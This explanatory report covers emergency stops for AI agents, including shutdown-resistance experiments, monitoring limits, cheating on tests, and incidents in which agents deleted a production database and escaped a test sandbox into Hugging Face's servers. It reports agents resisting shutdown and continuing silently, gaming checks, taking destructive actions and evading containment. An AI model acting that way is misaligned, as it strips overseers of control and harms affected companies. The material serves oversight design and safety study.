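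Attackers may also target the switch itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malicious software built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Perez notes that they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A kill switch for AI agents needs the same protection as the most sensitive system those agents can reach, and it is easier to protect if it is small and very few people can change it.

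A kill switch should stop the AI by default. In process plants, engineers commonly design automatic shutdowns so that losing power or signal puts the process in a safe state. Similarly, an AI agent's bank connection should refuse payments unless they are currently authorized. This default applies to the AI's authority, not to the process it controls. An insulin pump, for example, should stop accepting commands from faulty dosing software but keep delivering insulin.

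### How long a stop takes

The stop time depends largely on how the order to stop reaches the agents. In the invented invoice company, agents pay 20 invoices a minute, at an average of $500 each. Suppose the supervisor stops them by changing a flag in a shared record from "run" to "stop". The service that issues access tokens, which are temporary passes that let agents use the bank connection, reads this flag every 30 seconds. Each token is valid for 15 minutes, and the bank connection accepts it until it expires, without checking the flag. Each payment takes a minute to go through.

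In the worst case, the supervisor sets the flag just after the service has read it. Almost 30 seconds later, the service issues one more token. An agent uses that token for its full 15 minutes and starts a payment in the last second, and the payment takes effect a minute later. The delays add up:

**stop time = wait until the flag is read + life of the token + length of the action**

This comes to 0.5 + 15 + 1, or 16.5 minutes. At 20 payments a minute, up to 330 payments worth $165,000 go out after the supervisor decides to stop.

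That figure assumes that every agent received a fresh token at the last moment, as might happen after a restart. If the tokens expire at different times, the average one has 7.5 minutes left, and the average wait for the flag is 15 seconds. The agents would then make about 175 payments, worth $87,500, after the decision. Some of these may be harmless, but the supervisor doesn't know which.

The remedy is to have the payment gateway, the program through which every payment must pass, check the flag on each call. If the gateway also refreshes its copy of the flag every 5 seconds, it no longer matters how long the token stays valid.

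| Arrangement | Longest stop time | Payments after the decision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag read every 30 seconds, 15-minute tokens | 16.5 minutes | 330 | $165,000 |
| Flag read every 30 seconds, 1-minute tokens | 2.5 minutes | 50 | $25,000 |
| Gateway checks a flag refreshed every 5 seconds | 65 seconds | About 22 | About $11,000 |

Shorter tokens provide most of the improvement, but each agent must renew its token 15 times as often, and a brief fault in the token service stops every agent. With the gateway check, the payment itself takes 60 of the remaining 65 seconds, so refreshing the flag every second would prevent only one or two more payments. To prevent more, the company would have to cancel payments that have already reached the bank, which is part of settling in-flight actions.

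These figures don't include the time it takes to notice a fault and decide to act. A company with a 65-second stop can still lose far more than $11,000 if the supervisor hesitates for an hour.

### Permission that runs out

The gateway needs a rule for when it cannot read the flag. If it keeps using its last copy, the agents can keep paying during a network fault and the supervisor cannot stop them. If it refuses payments once its copy is more than 15 seconds old, the agents can pay only while someone or something keeps renewing their permission. Engineers call this renewal a *keep-alive signal*. Some trains use the same principle and brake unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal.

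A keep-alive signal is meant to stop the agents when the connection is lost, but harmless faults can also trigger a stop. Suppose one refresh in 1,000 fails at random. The gateway makes 17,280 refreshes a day, so if a single miss stopped the agents, they would stop about 17 times a day. With a 15-second limit, they stop only after three misses in a row, which would happen at random about once in 160 years.

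Real faults come in clusters, though. A one-minute network outage makes 12 refreshes fail together, so in practice the agents will stop about as often as the connection drops for more than 15 seconds. If it stays down for ten minutes, 200 invoices arrive, of which 30 (15%) are urgent. The 12 clerks on shift can each pay 20 invoices an hour by hand, or 40 in total in ten minutes, so they can cover the urgent ones if they have another way to reach the bank. An accidental stop is an annoyance for this company, but it can be much worse for a fleet of robotaxis. In Wuhan, the cars appear to have stopped in traffic because they lost contact with their operator.

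False stops also tempt people to weaken the signal. An engineer who has been woken three times in a month may extend the limit from 15 seconds to an hour. Most false stops will then disappear, but a supervisor who loses contact with the gateway may have to wait an hour for the agents to stop. A better remedy is a second, independent connection for the signal.

If a program renews the permission automatically, the keep-alive signal shows only that the program is running, not that the agents are behaving. Someone or something still has to withhold the renewal when they misbehave. Requiring a person to renew it every few minutes is less safe than it sounds, because people who press the same button hundreds of times a week soon do it without looking.

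### Licences in chips

Some researchers would build the keep-alive signal into the chips that run AI. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley told Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none came. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a similar system of "operating licenses". Perez describes a security module on the chip that would tie its operation to a licence key the owner must renew periodically. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), a critique of such plans from the Center for Data Innovation, describes a similar RAND proposal called offline licensing.

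What a licence can be used for depends on how often it must be renewed. If a chip needs a new key every month and the authorities withhold the key in an emergency, the chip may keep running for up to a month. Monthly renewal could enforce a treaty or an export rule, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is doing damage. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would be fast enough, but any fault that kept the signal from a data centre for more than a minute would halt everything there, including work for hospitals or banks that had nothing to do with the agent.

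The licence keys would also be a very attractive target, because a thief or hostile government that got hold of the system could switch off many data centres at once. As a warning about security hardware, CNAS (2024) cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door through which officials could read private data. Versions of the licensing technology already exist, according to Axios, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them, and it supports funding research into their security.

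Less ambitious hardware controls may be easier to introduce. Besides chip kill switches, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on the connections between chips, and measurements from outside a data centre that indicate what kind of work is running there. Another proposal would let American companies export small groups of chips but make it hard for buyers to combine them into a supercomputer. The Center for Data Innovation considers this much narrower and less controversial than licensing. These controls mainly restrict who can build up a lot of computing power, so they would do little to help a company whose agents are already misdirecting payments.

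Chip licences appeal to people who worry about an AI system that has spread beyond its owner's machines. Michael Vermeer of RAND considers local cut-offs trivial and a global one almost impossible. He told Hall that defenders can contain a system with existing security tools if they know which machines it is on. His two judgements differ mostly because an owner can list its own servers, but nobody has a complete list of the machines that hold a copy of a model anyone can download. For the worst cases, Vermeer has explored a much more speculative idea, AI agents that would hunt down and disrupt a rogue system. According to CNAS, even chip licences would require the countries with access to the most advanced chips to agree to build the mechanism into all of them.

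Most organisations need only the local version of a full shutdown, but it has to cover their accounts with cloud and model providers as well as the machines in their own building.

### Why an AI system might resist being stopped

A switch outside the AI matters more if the AI may resist being shut down. The usual theoretical reason to expect resistance is that a system cannot finish its task after a shutdown, so almost any goal gives it some reason to avoid one, even if it has no fear of death or wish to live.

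The *off-switch game*, a mathematical model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues published in 2017, shows when a robot has a reason to allow shutdown instead of resisting it. The robot wants to do what is good for a person but is unsure whether a certain action is. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is and stops the robot only when the action is bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, so the robot does better by letting her control the switch. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain that the action is good, and it becomes a disadvantage if she is a poor judge. If she is right only half the time, waiting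 is worth 3.5 − 3, or 0.5, which is less than acting without her.

The result depends on the robot wanting what is good for the person, which a supervisor doubts when she reaches for the switch. Thornley (2024) drops that assumption in *The Shutdown Problem* and proves that agents meeting a few innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running, it will try to prevent the press, and if it prefers being off, it will try to get itself shut down.

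In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how widely such arguments apply. He gives the example of his dog, who will eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog's preference seems to depend on whether anyone has objected, and an AI could have preferences like that too. Thorstad also notes that an agent may care about other things, such as what people want, that weigh against keeping itself running.

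Even a designer who wants the AI to put shutdown first has trouble expressing that as a score. If the penalty for ignoring a stop command is 1,000 points, the AI still gains by ignoring it to finish a task worth 1,001. Perez cites a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty is enough, so designers would have to rank obeying the command above every other goal. But that ranking helps only if everything around the AI can cope when it stops and still end up safe, so shutdown still depends on the fallback.

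### The Palisade experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down in the middle of a task. As Thorstad describes it, the researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

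OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. According to Perez, most models were more likely to resist when the researchers moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is meant to outrank anything the user writes.

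Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reply from the same year, offered a simpler explanation: the models had conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and nobody had made clear which came first. The researchers rebuilt the test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted even a short delay as a failure, a stricter measure than Palisade's. The model complied immediately in 7% of runs without a warning and in 84% when the user's message told it to comply. When the instructions stated that shutdown came before everything else and explained how to comply, it complied immediately in every run.

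Adding that a newer model would replace it after the shutdown made no difference. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. All three models also complied every time the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

This is good evidence that the models were trying to finish their work rather than protect their own existence, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to stop them. Google DeepMind found that even in its own version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the ones it had written, so small changes in wording have large effects. The researchers did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they saw a risk of accidents from instructions that seem clear to their writer.

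One commenter on the post argued that the models may well have seen that avoiding shutdown was useful for the task, but given more weight to an explicit order. If so, the order fixes one case and leaves the underlying reasoning in place. Someone replied that there was evidence only of resistance that serves the task at hand, not of a general drive to stay on. The distinction matters little to a supervisor, because the agent she wants to stop usually hasn't finished its task.

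Thorstad gives further reasons not to generalise from Palisade's results. The results come from a single kind of task, in which resisting did no significant harm, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions. Models also often treated the situation as a possible test. In Google DeepMind's version with an advance warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 89% of the runs where it failed to comply.

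### Results on newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models in October 2026 with a method that makes the test harder to recognise. The researchers cut off recordings of agents doing software work, inserted a request to shut down, and recorded the model's next response. The recordings came from two sets of standard test tasks and one set of real sessions between developers and agents. The models could ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which showed whether the request came from the authorised operator.

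Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of test tasks, 3.6% on the other, and 1.4% on the real sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that anyone can download, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The table shows the results for all seven models on those tasks. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers hid a false shutdown request in files or search results that the agent read.

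| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a false request, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check, most models either ignored a fair number of genuine requests or stopped for many false ones. Fable 5's failure rate fell from 23% to zero when it could verify the request, which suggests that most of its failures came from being unable to tell who sent it. If an agent stops for anyone, a competitor or a vandal can halt it by planting a sentence in an invoice. Perez describes a worse case, in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and got an agent to shut itself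 down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

On the real developer sessions, 61% of the failures still came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. The wording of the request also mattered. A message that the team had cancelled the task produced the fewest failures on all three sets. A message that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must stop sometimes made failures more likely, and Kimi K3 treated it as a reason to hurry.

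Supervisors also can't count on an agent to tell them it hasn't stopped. In 77% of the failures in runs without a signature check, the model kept working without saying so. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss most of these failures.

Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models issued after the request, so their rates measure how often a model tries to continue, not how often it would succeed. The tests cover only software work and goals that the user gave the model. They also cannot detect an agent that prevents its operator from making the request, and would score that agent as perfectly compliant.

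Even the low rates are too high for a company that runs many agents and relies on asking them to stop. Suppose the invoice company has 50 agents, and each ignores a stop request 3.6% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one ignores the request is 1 − 0.964^50, or about 84%. If the rate is 0.3%, the chance is still about 14%. Copies of the same model will probably tend to fail together, which makes failures less frequent but means more agents fail at once.

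A plainly worded, signed shutdown request is still worth sending, because agents that comply can finish their records before they stop. Operators should close the bank connection before sending the request, and start the timer that forces the shutdown when they send it.

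## What should trigger a stop, and who decides

A stop can begin when an AI system crosses a limit, a reading looks wrong, a monitoring program raises an alarm, an employee gets worried, or an agent sends a stop request. The right mix of triggers depends mainly on how quickly the system could do serious harm and how disruptive a needless stop would be.

The hypothetical invoice company could use all of them. Its agents pay 1,200 invoices an hour, or 20 a minute, at an average of $500 each. Fifteen percent of the invoices are urgent, and each of the 12 clerks on shift can pay 20 an hour by hand.

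| Trigger | Example at the invoice company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The agents pay more than 30 invoices in a minute, or try to change a supplier's bank account | Misses harm that stays within the limit |
| Sign of ill health | The supplier list has not updated since yesterday | Often has a harmless cause |
| Alarm from a monitor | A second program finds that a payment doesn't match its invoice | Misses some faults and raises false alarms |
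| Human judgement | A supplier phones a clerk to say its money hasn't arrived | Slow, and depends on somebody speaking up |
| The agent's own request | An agent finds two account numbers for one supplier and declines to pay | A faulty agent may not recognise or report the problem |

The most dependable triggers are hard limits on spending and speed and bans on specific actions, because a simple program can enforce them without judging whether an action makes sense. Signs of trouble can give an earlier warning, such as missing inputs, data unlike anything the designers tested, or oscillation, as when a system repeatedly opens and closes the same coolant valve. These signs usually justify a safe mode rather than a full shutdown, since the cause may be trivial.

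Monitors can catch subtler problems, but they are less reliable on complicated work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested how well language models could detect cheating in the records of other models' programming. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on simple tasks but only 42% to 65% on tasks that involved many files.

### Letting the agent quit

An agent is sometimes best placed to notice a problem, because it is the one working with the contradictory instructions or the broken tool. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to an Anthropic finding cited in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Since 2025 several groups have tested whether giving agents an explicit way to quit makes them safer.

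In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, health records and door locks. Each request left out something the agent needed to know to act safely. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Telling agents they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them they *must* quit in certain situations, such as when they couldn't rule out harm, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

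Models varied widely around these averages. With the firm instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, never quit. Quitting 72% of ordinary work, such as processing invoices, would make an agent useless, but helpfulness fell little in this test, partly because the researchers chose tasks that were likely to go wrong and most agents were doing them badly anyway.

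Zhong and colleagues gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions. When the models could flag the task for a human and exit, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested agents on programming problems that they could solve honestly but that had faulty automatic checkers. Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

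| What the agents had | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in their instructions | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and Gomez found no detectable increase in cost or drop in the number of problems solved. The other two, both Gemini models, still cheated, and one of them cheated slightly more often when it had only the tool or only the policy. The study used only nine faulty problems, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work.

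When agents did file a report, it identified a real defect 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for concerns that a monitor picked out of the agents' reasoning. An agent's request to stop is therefore worth acting on, but the lack of a request is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. In a study by Luo and colleagues, cited by Gomez, 13 models faced tasks they could not complete, and most stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have. *AgentAbstain* (2026) extends this kind of test to legitimate tasks that become impossible or harmful after the agent has started, which is closer to what happens in a payment system.

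Someone also has to answer the requests. If the invoice agents flagged one invoice in 100, they would send 12 requests an hour, which would occupy one clerk full time at five minutes each. A company can afford that, but if it lets the requests pile up, its staff will learn to switch the option off.

### The time budget

A trigger is fast enough only if the whole response fits into the time available:

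**time to notice + time to decide + stop time < time to serious harm**

The company has to define "serious". Suppose it can absorb a loss of $100,000. If a fault diverts every payment, the company loses $10,000 a minute and reaches that limit in ten minutes. The best stop arrangement described earlier takes 65 seconds, which leaves just under nine minutes to notice the fault and decide to stop. If a monitor compares payments with the supplier list every five minutes, the supervisor may have less than four minutes left when the alarm reaches her. That gives her time to press a button, but not to investigate first. The slowest arrangement takes 16.5 minutes, so the loss could exceed $100,000 even if she acted as soon as the fault began.

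If the fault diverts one payment in ten, the company has 100 minutes instead. That is enough time for a person to decide, unless the smaller fault also takes ten times as long to notice.

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, leaving no time for a human decision. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, who posts as lifeof_jer, identified the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the agent had run into a credential mismatch and that the cloud provider, Railway, let it take destructive actions without confirmation.

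The agent needed only one request to make the deletion, so a trigger had to act before that request went through. When the founder asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. A hard limit at Railway that refused deletions, or held them until a person confirmed, would not have depended on the agent following those rules.

The other remedy is to lengthen the time to serious harm. Railway afterwards extended its policy of 48-hour delays on deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. If a customer's agent deletes something on Friday night, the service may still go down at once, but the customer has until Sunday night to notice and prevent permanent loss.

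### Knight Capital, August 2012

A firm can also fail to stop a system when it has minutes to do so. Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The software was not AI, but it placed orders without a person approving each one. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

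The software took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the software's features, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

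In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on August 1. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused setting started the old code on the eighth server. The code lacked its counter, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' requests. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

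When the market opened, senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building up in an account for trades the system could not match to customers' orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff also couldn't tell where the trades were coming from, because the account collected them from several sources.

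Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If these had built up evenly, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second. Even at a tenth of that pace, an automatic limit would have stopped the trading within ten seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

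Instead, the technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible repair, but here it exposed the old Power Peg code on those servers too. More customer orders then set off the same fault, and the losses grew faster.

The repair was a reasonable guess, but the team should have disconnected from the market before trying it. Disconnecting would have stopped the faulty trading whatever its cause. If Knight had disconnected after five minutes, and the positions had grown evenly, it would have held about a ninth of the positions it ended up with. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident, and its technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the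 market".

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced that the settlement was the first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to the markets. Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks kept using test data following a weekend drill. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

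### The cost of false alarms

Knight's case is a strong argument for stopping automatically at the first sign of trouble, but a busy system produces many such signs.

The invoice agents make 28,800 payments a day. A monitor that checks each one and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones would produce about 29 false alarms a day. If each alarm stops every agent for 30 minutes, one day's payments cause 14.4 hours of downtime. If each alarm instead holds only the flagged payment while a clerk spends five minutes checking it, the checks take 2.4 hours of staff time and the other payments go out as usual.

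Downtime would reach 14.4 hours a day only if the agents still processed the full day's invoices. Agents make no payments while stopped, and so raise no alarms, which means downtime would settle at about nine hours a day. Somebody else would have to process more than a third of the invoices. With either amount of downtime, the company would switch the monitor off within a week.

False alarms also wear down the people who receive them. If the company has ten real faults a year, as in the earlier example, its monitor raises more than 1,000 false alarms for each real fault. After dismissing that many, a supervisor will probably dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

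Real faults usually affect more than one payment, though, so the company can use the number of alarms to distinguish them from false alarms. It could hold only the flagged payment after a single alarm but stop all the agents if four alarms arrive within the same ten-minute block. If false alarms occur at random, they would trigger a full stop about three times a year. If a fault diverted one payment in ten and the monitor caught half of those, there would be about one alarm a minute. The full stop would then usually come within four to eight minutes, after the fault had diverted less than $10,000.

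False alarms can also cluster. A supplier that changes its invoice format could cause dozens in an hour, so the company should expect more than three needless stops a year. It can tolerate ten or 20 a year, but not 29 a day.

### Voting between sensors

Requiring several sensors to agree also reduces false alarms. Process plants commonly use three sensors and stop when any two detect danger, so one broken sensor can neither halt the plant nor prevent a necessary stop.

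The invoice company could do the same with three checks on each payment. One compares the account number with the supplier list, another compares the amount with the purchase order, and the third uses a language model to read the agent's reasons for paying. Suppose, using invented rates, that each check flags 0.1% of good payments and misses 10% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

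| The payment is stopped when | False alarms | Bad payments missed |
|---|---|---|
| A single check flags it, with no others in use | 29 a day | 10% |
| Any one of three flags it | 86 a day | 0.1% |
| Any two of three flag it | One every 12 days | 2.8% |
| All three flag it | One in 95 years | 27% |

Requiring two of the three checks to agree is popular because it misses fewer bad payments and raises fewer false alarms than a single check. But acting on any one of the three alarms would miss far fewer bad payments still, so that rule makes sense where a mistake would be disastrous and a false alarm would do little harm. Voting is also slower. If the checks need one second, ten seconds and five minutes, a company that acts on any alarm can respond after one second, while one that waits for two alarms needs at least ten.

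The larger weakness is that the checks may not be independent. If a thief has altered the records that all three rely on, all three will approve the payment, whatever the voting rule.

Axios reported that Anthropic ran its AI monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. If each run had been an independent coin toss, the chance of missing a given attack all ten times would have been about one in 1,000. The same monitor, run again, mostly misses the same attacks, so a second monitor needs to look at different evidence.

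### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well models could attack software, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents used leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws to look for the test's answers outside their environment.

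OpenAI models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report by OpenAI. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had not planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The report's timeline shows several points when somebody could have stopped the models.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
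|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages in a shared software store and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant it was |
| June 27 | Set off a security alert in the research network | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that stopping was not required |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store, in which they had gained administrator control | Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it |
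| July 7–8 | Found a new way onto the internet | Had just resumed the tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not notice |
| July 19 | Set off another alert, at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | Connected the activity with the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on July 16, and told the company |

OpenAI already had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, since the company had improved its monitors with the incident in mind.

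Missing monitors also explain only part of the failure, and better detection might not have changed what people decided. On June 27 an alarm worked and responders correctly traced it to the agents, but the people on call decided that the test could continue. On July 5 they found much more serious damage, repaired it and restarted the tests two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing.

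Even on July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time the agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By July 23 staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another one still running.

The agents had little reason to stop on their own. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes, and it now gives models more training that rewards them for reporting a broken task or stopping. Some agents declined to join the attack, but nobody was watching for their objections.

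Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They must therefore pause it if they are still unsure, whereas on June 27 staff seem to have needed a reason to stop. The rule still leaves room for judgement, because a responder could call an alarm false when the activity is real but looks harmless, which is roughly what happened in June.

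OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert, and it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation would avoid a delay of up to an hour, since the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and they then have another 30 minutes to decide. An hour would have been quick enough in July, when about three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in, but it would be too long for the invoice company, which may have only ten minutes.

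### Who may stop the system

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Different people should usually hold these two powers. Anyone on shift who understands the system should be able to stop it without asking permission, but a restart should need approval from a named person with more authority and time to look at the evidence. At the invoice company, the supervisor could then trigger the safe mode at three in the morning without waking the finance director.

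The threshold for stopping should be low when a needless stop costs much less than a delayed one. Suppose a needless 30-minute stop costs the company $2,000 in overtime and late fees, while waiting ten minutes for a manager's permission during a real theft costs $100,000. The supervisor should then stop the agents whenever she thinks the chance of theft is above about 2%. Even if she follows this rule perfectly, most of her stops may be unnecessary, but the rule will still save the company money.

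The threshold for stopping depends on the fallback. If the clerks have no list of urgent invoices and a false stop costs $50,000, she should not stop the system until the chance of theft reaches about one in three. People hesitate to press the button partly because they know what will follow, so a company that wants quick decisions has to keep the losses from a stop small.

The company also has to protect people who stop the system and turn out to be wrong. The late payments caused by a needless stop are easier to see than the theft prevented by an early one. A supervisor who is reprimanded for a false alarm will wait for proof next time. The company should promise in writing not to punish stops made in good faith, and reviews should judge the decision by what the supervisor knew at the time. Reviews should also examine cases where people saw a warning and let the system keep running, because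 otherwise only those who stop it have to explain themselves.

Written protection will not help much if her manager's bonus depends on the number of invoices the agents pay. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on that number should also be able to order a stop. The company can agree with its suppliers in advance on how it will handle delays.

AI companies face the same pressure on a larger scale, but OpenAI has sometimes accepted delays. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. An employee known as roon, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thought it a good sign that OpenAI had taken down "a well loved system" even though this slowed the company down. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused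 some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

A company that pauses alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary but that no lab can risk one alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition asking the US government to back an international way of slowing development. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers are also urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. Industry-wide restraint would ease the pressure on an executive deciding whether to halt a training run, but a night-shift supervisor would still need her own company's permission to use the kill switch.

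## What laws require and when governments may order a shutdown

Some rules require the people who make or run an automated system to be able to stop it, and others would let officials order them to stop it. As of early December 2026, the binding duties in force apply to trading software and are not specific to AI. The United States has no law written specifically to let officials shut down an AI system, but members of Congress have proposed one and California's governor wants another.

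### Duties on operators

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Safe mode, shutdown or button | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of "high-risk" AI systems | A stop button or similar procedure for the person overseeing the system | A shutdown that ends in a safe state | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU standards for algorithmic trading (RTS 6) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | The ability to cancel any or all open orders immediately | A button, plus plans for an orderly shutdown | In force since 2018 |
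| US market access rule (15c3-5) | Brokers with access to exchanges | Automatic limits that block excessive or mistaken orders | None of these, only hard limits | In force, adopted in 2010 |
| Multinational guidance on AI in industrial control systems | Nobody | Failsafe mechanisms that protect critical operations | Closest to a safe mode | Voluntary, December 2025 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody | Ways to take a faulty agent offline and limit what it can affect | A shutdown, with limits on damage | Voluntary, January 2026 |

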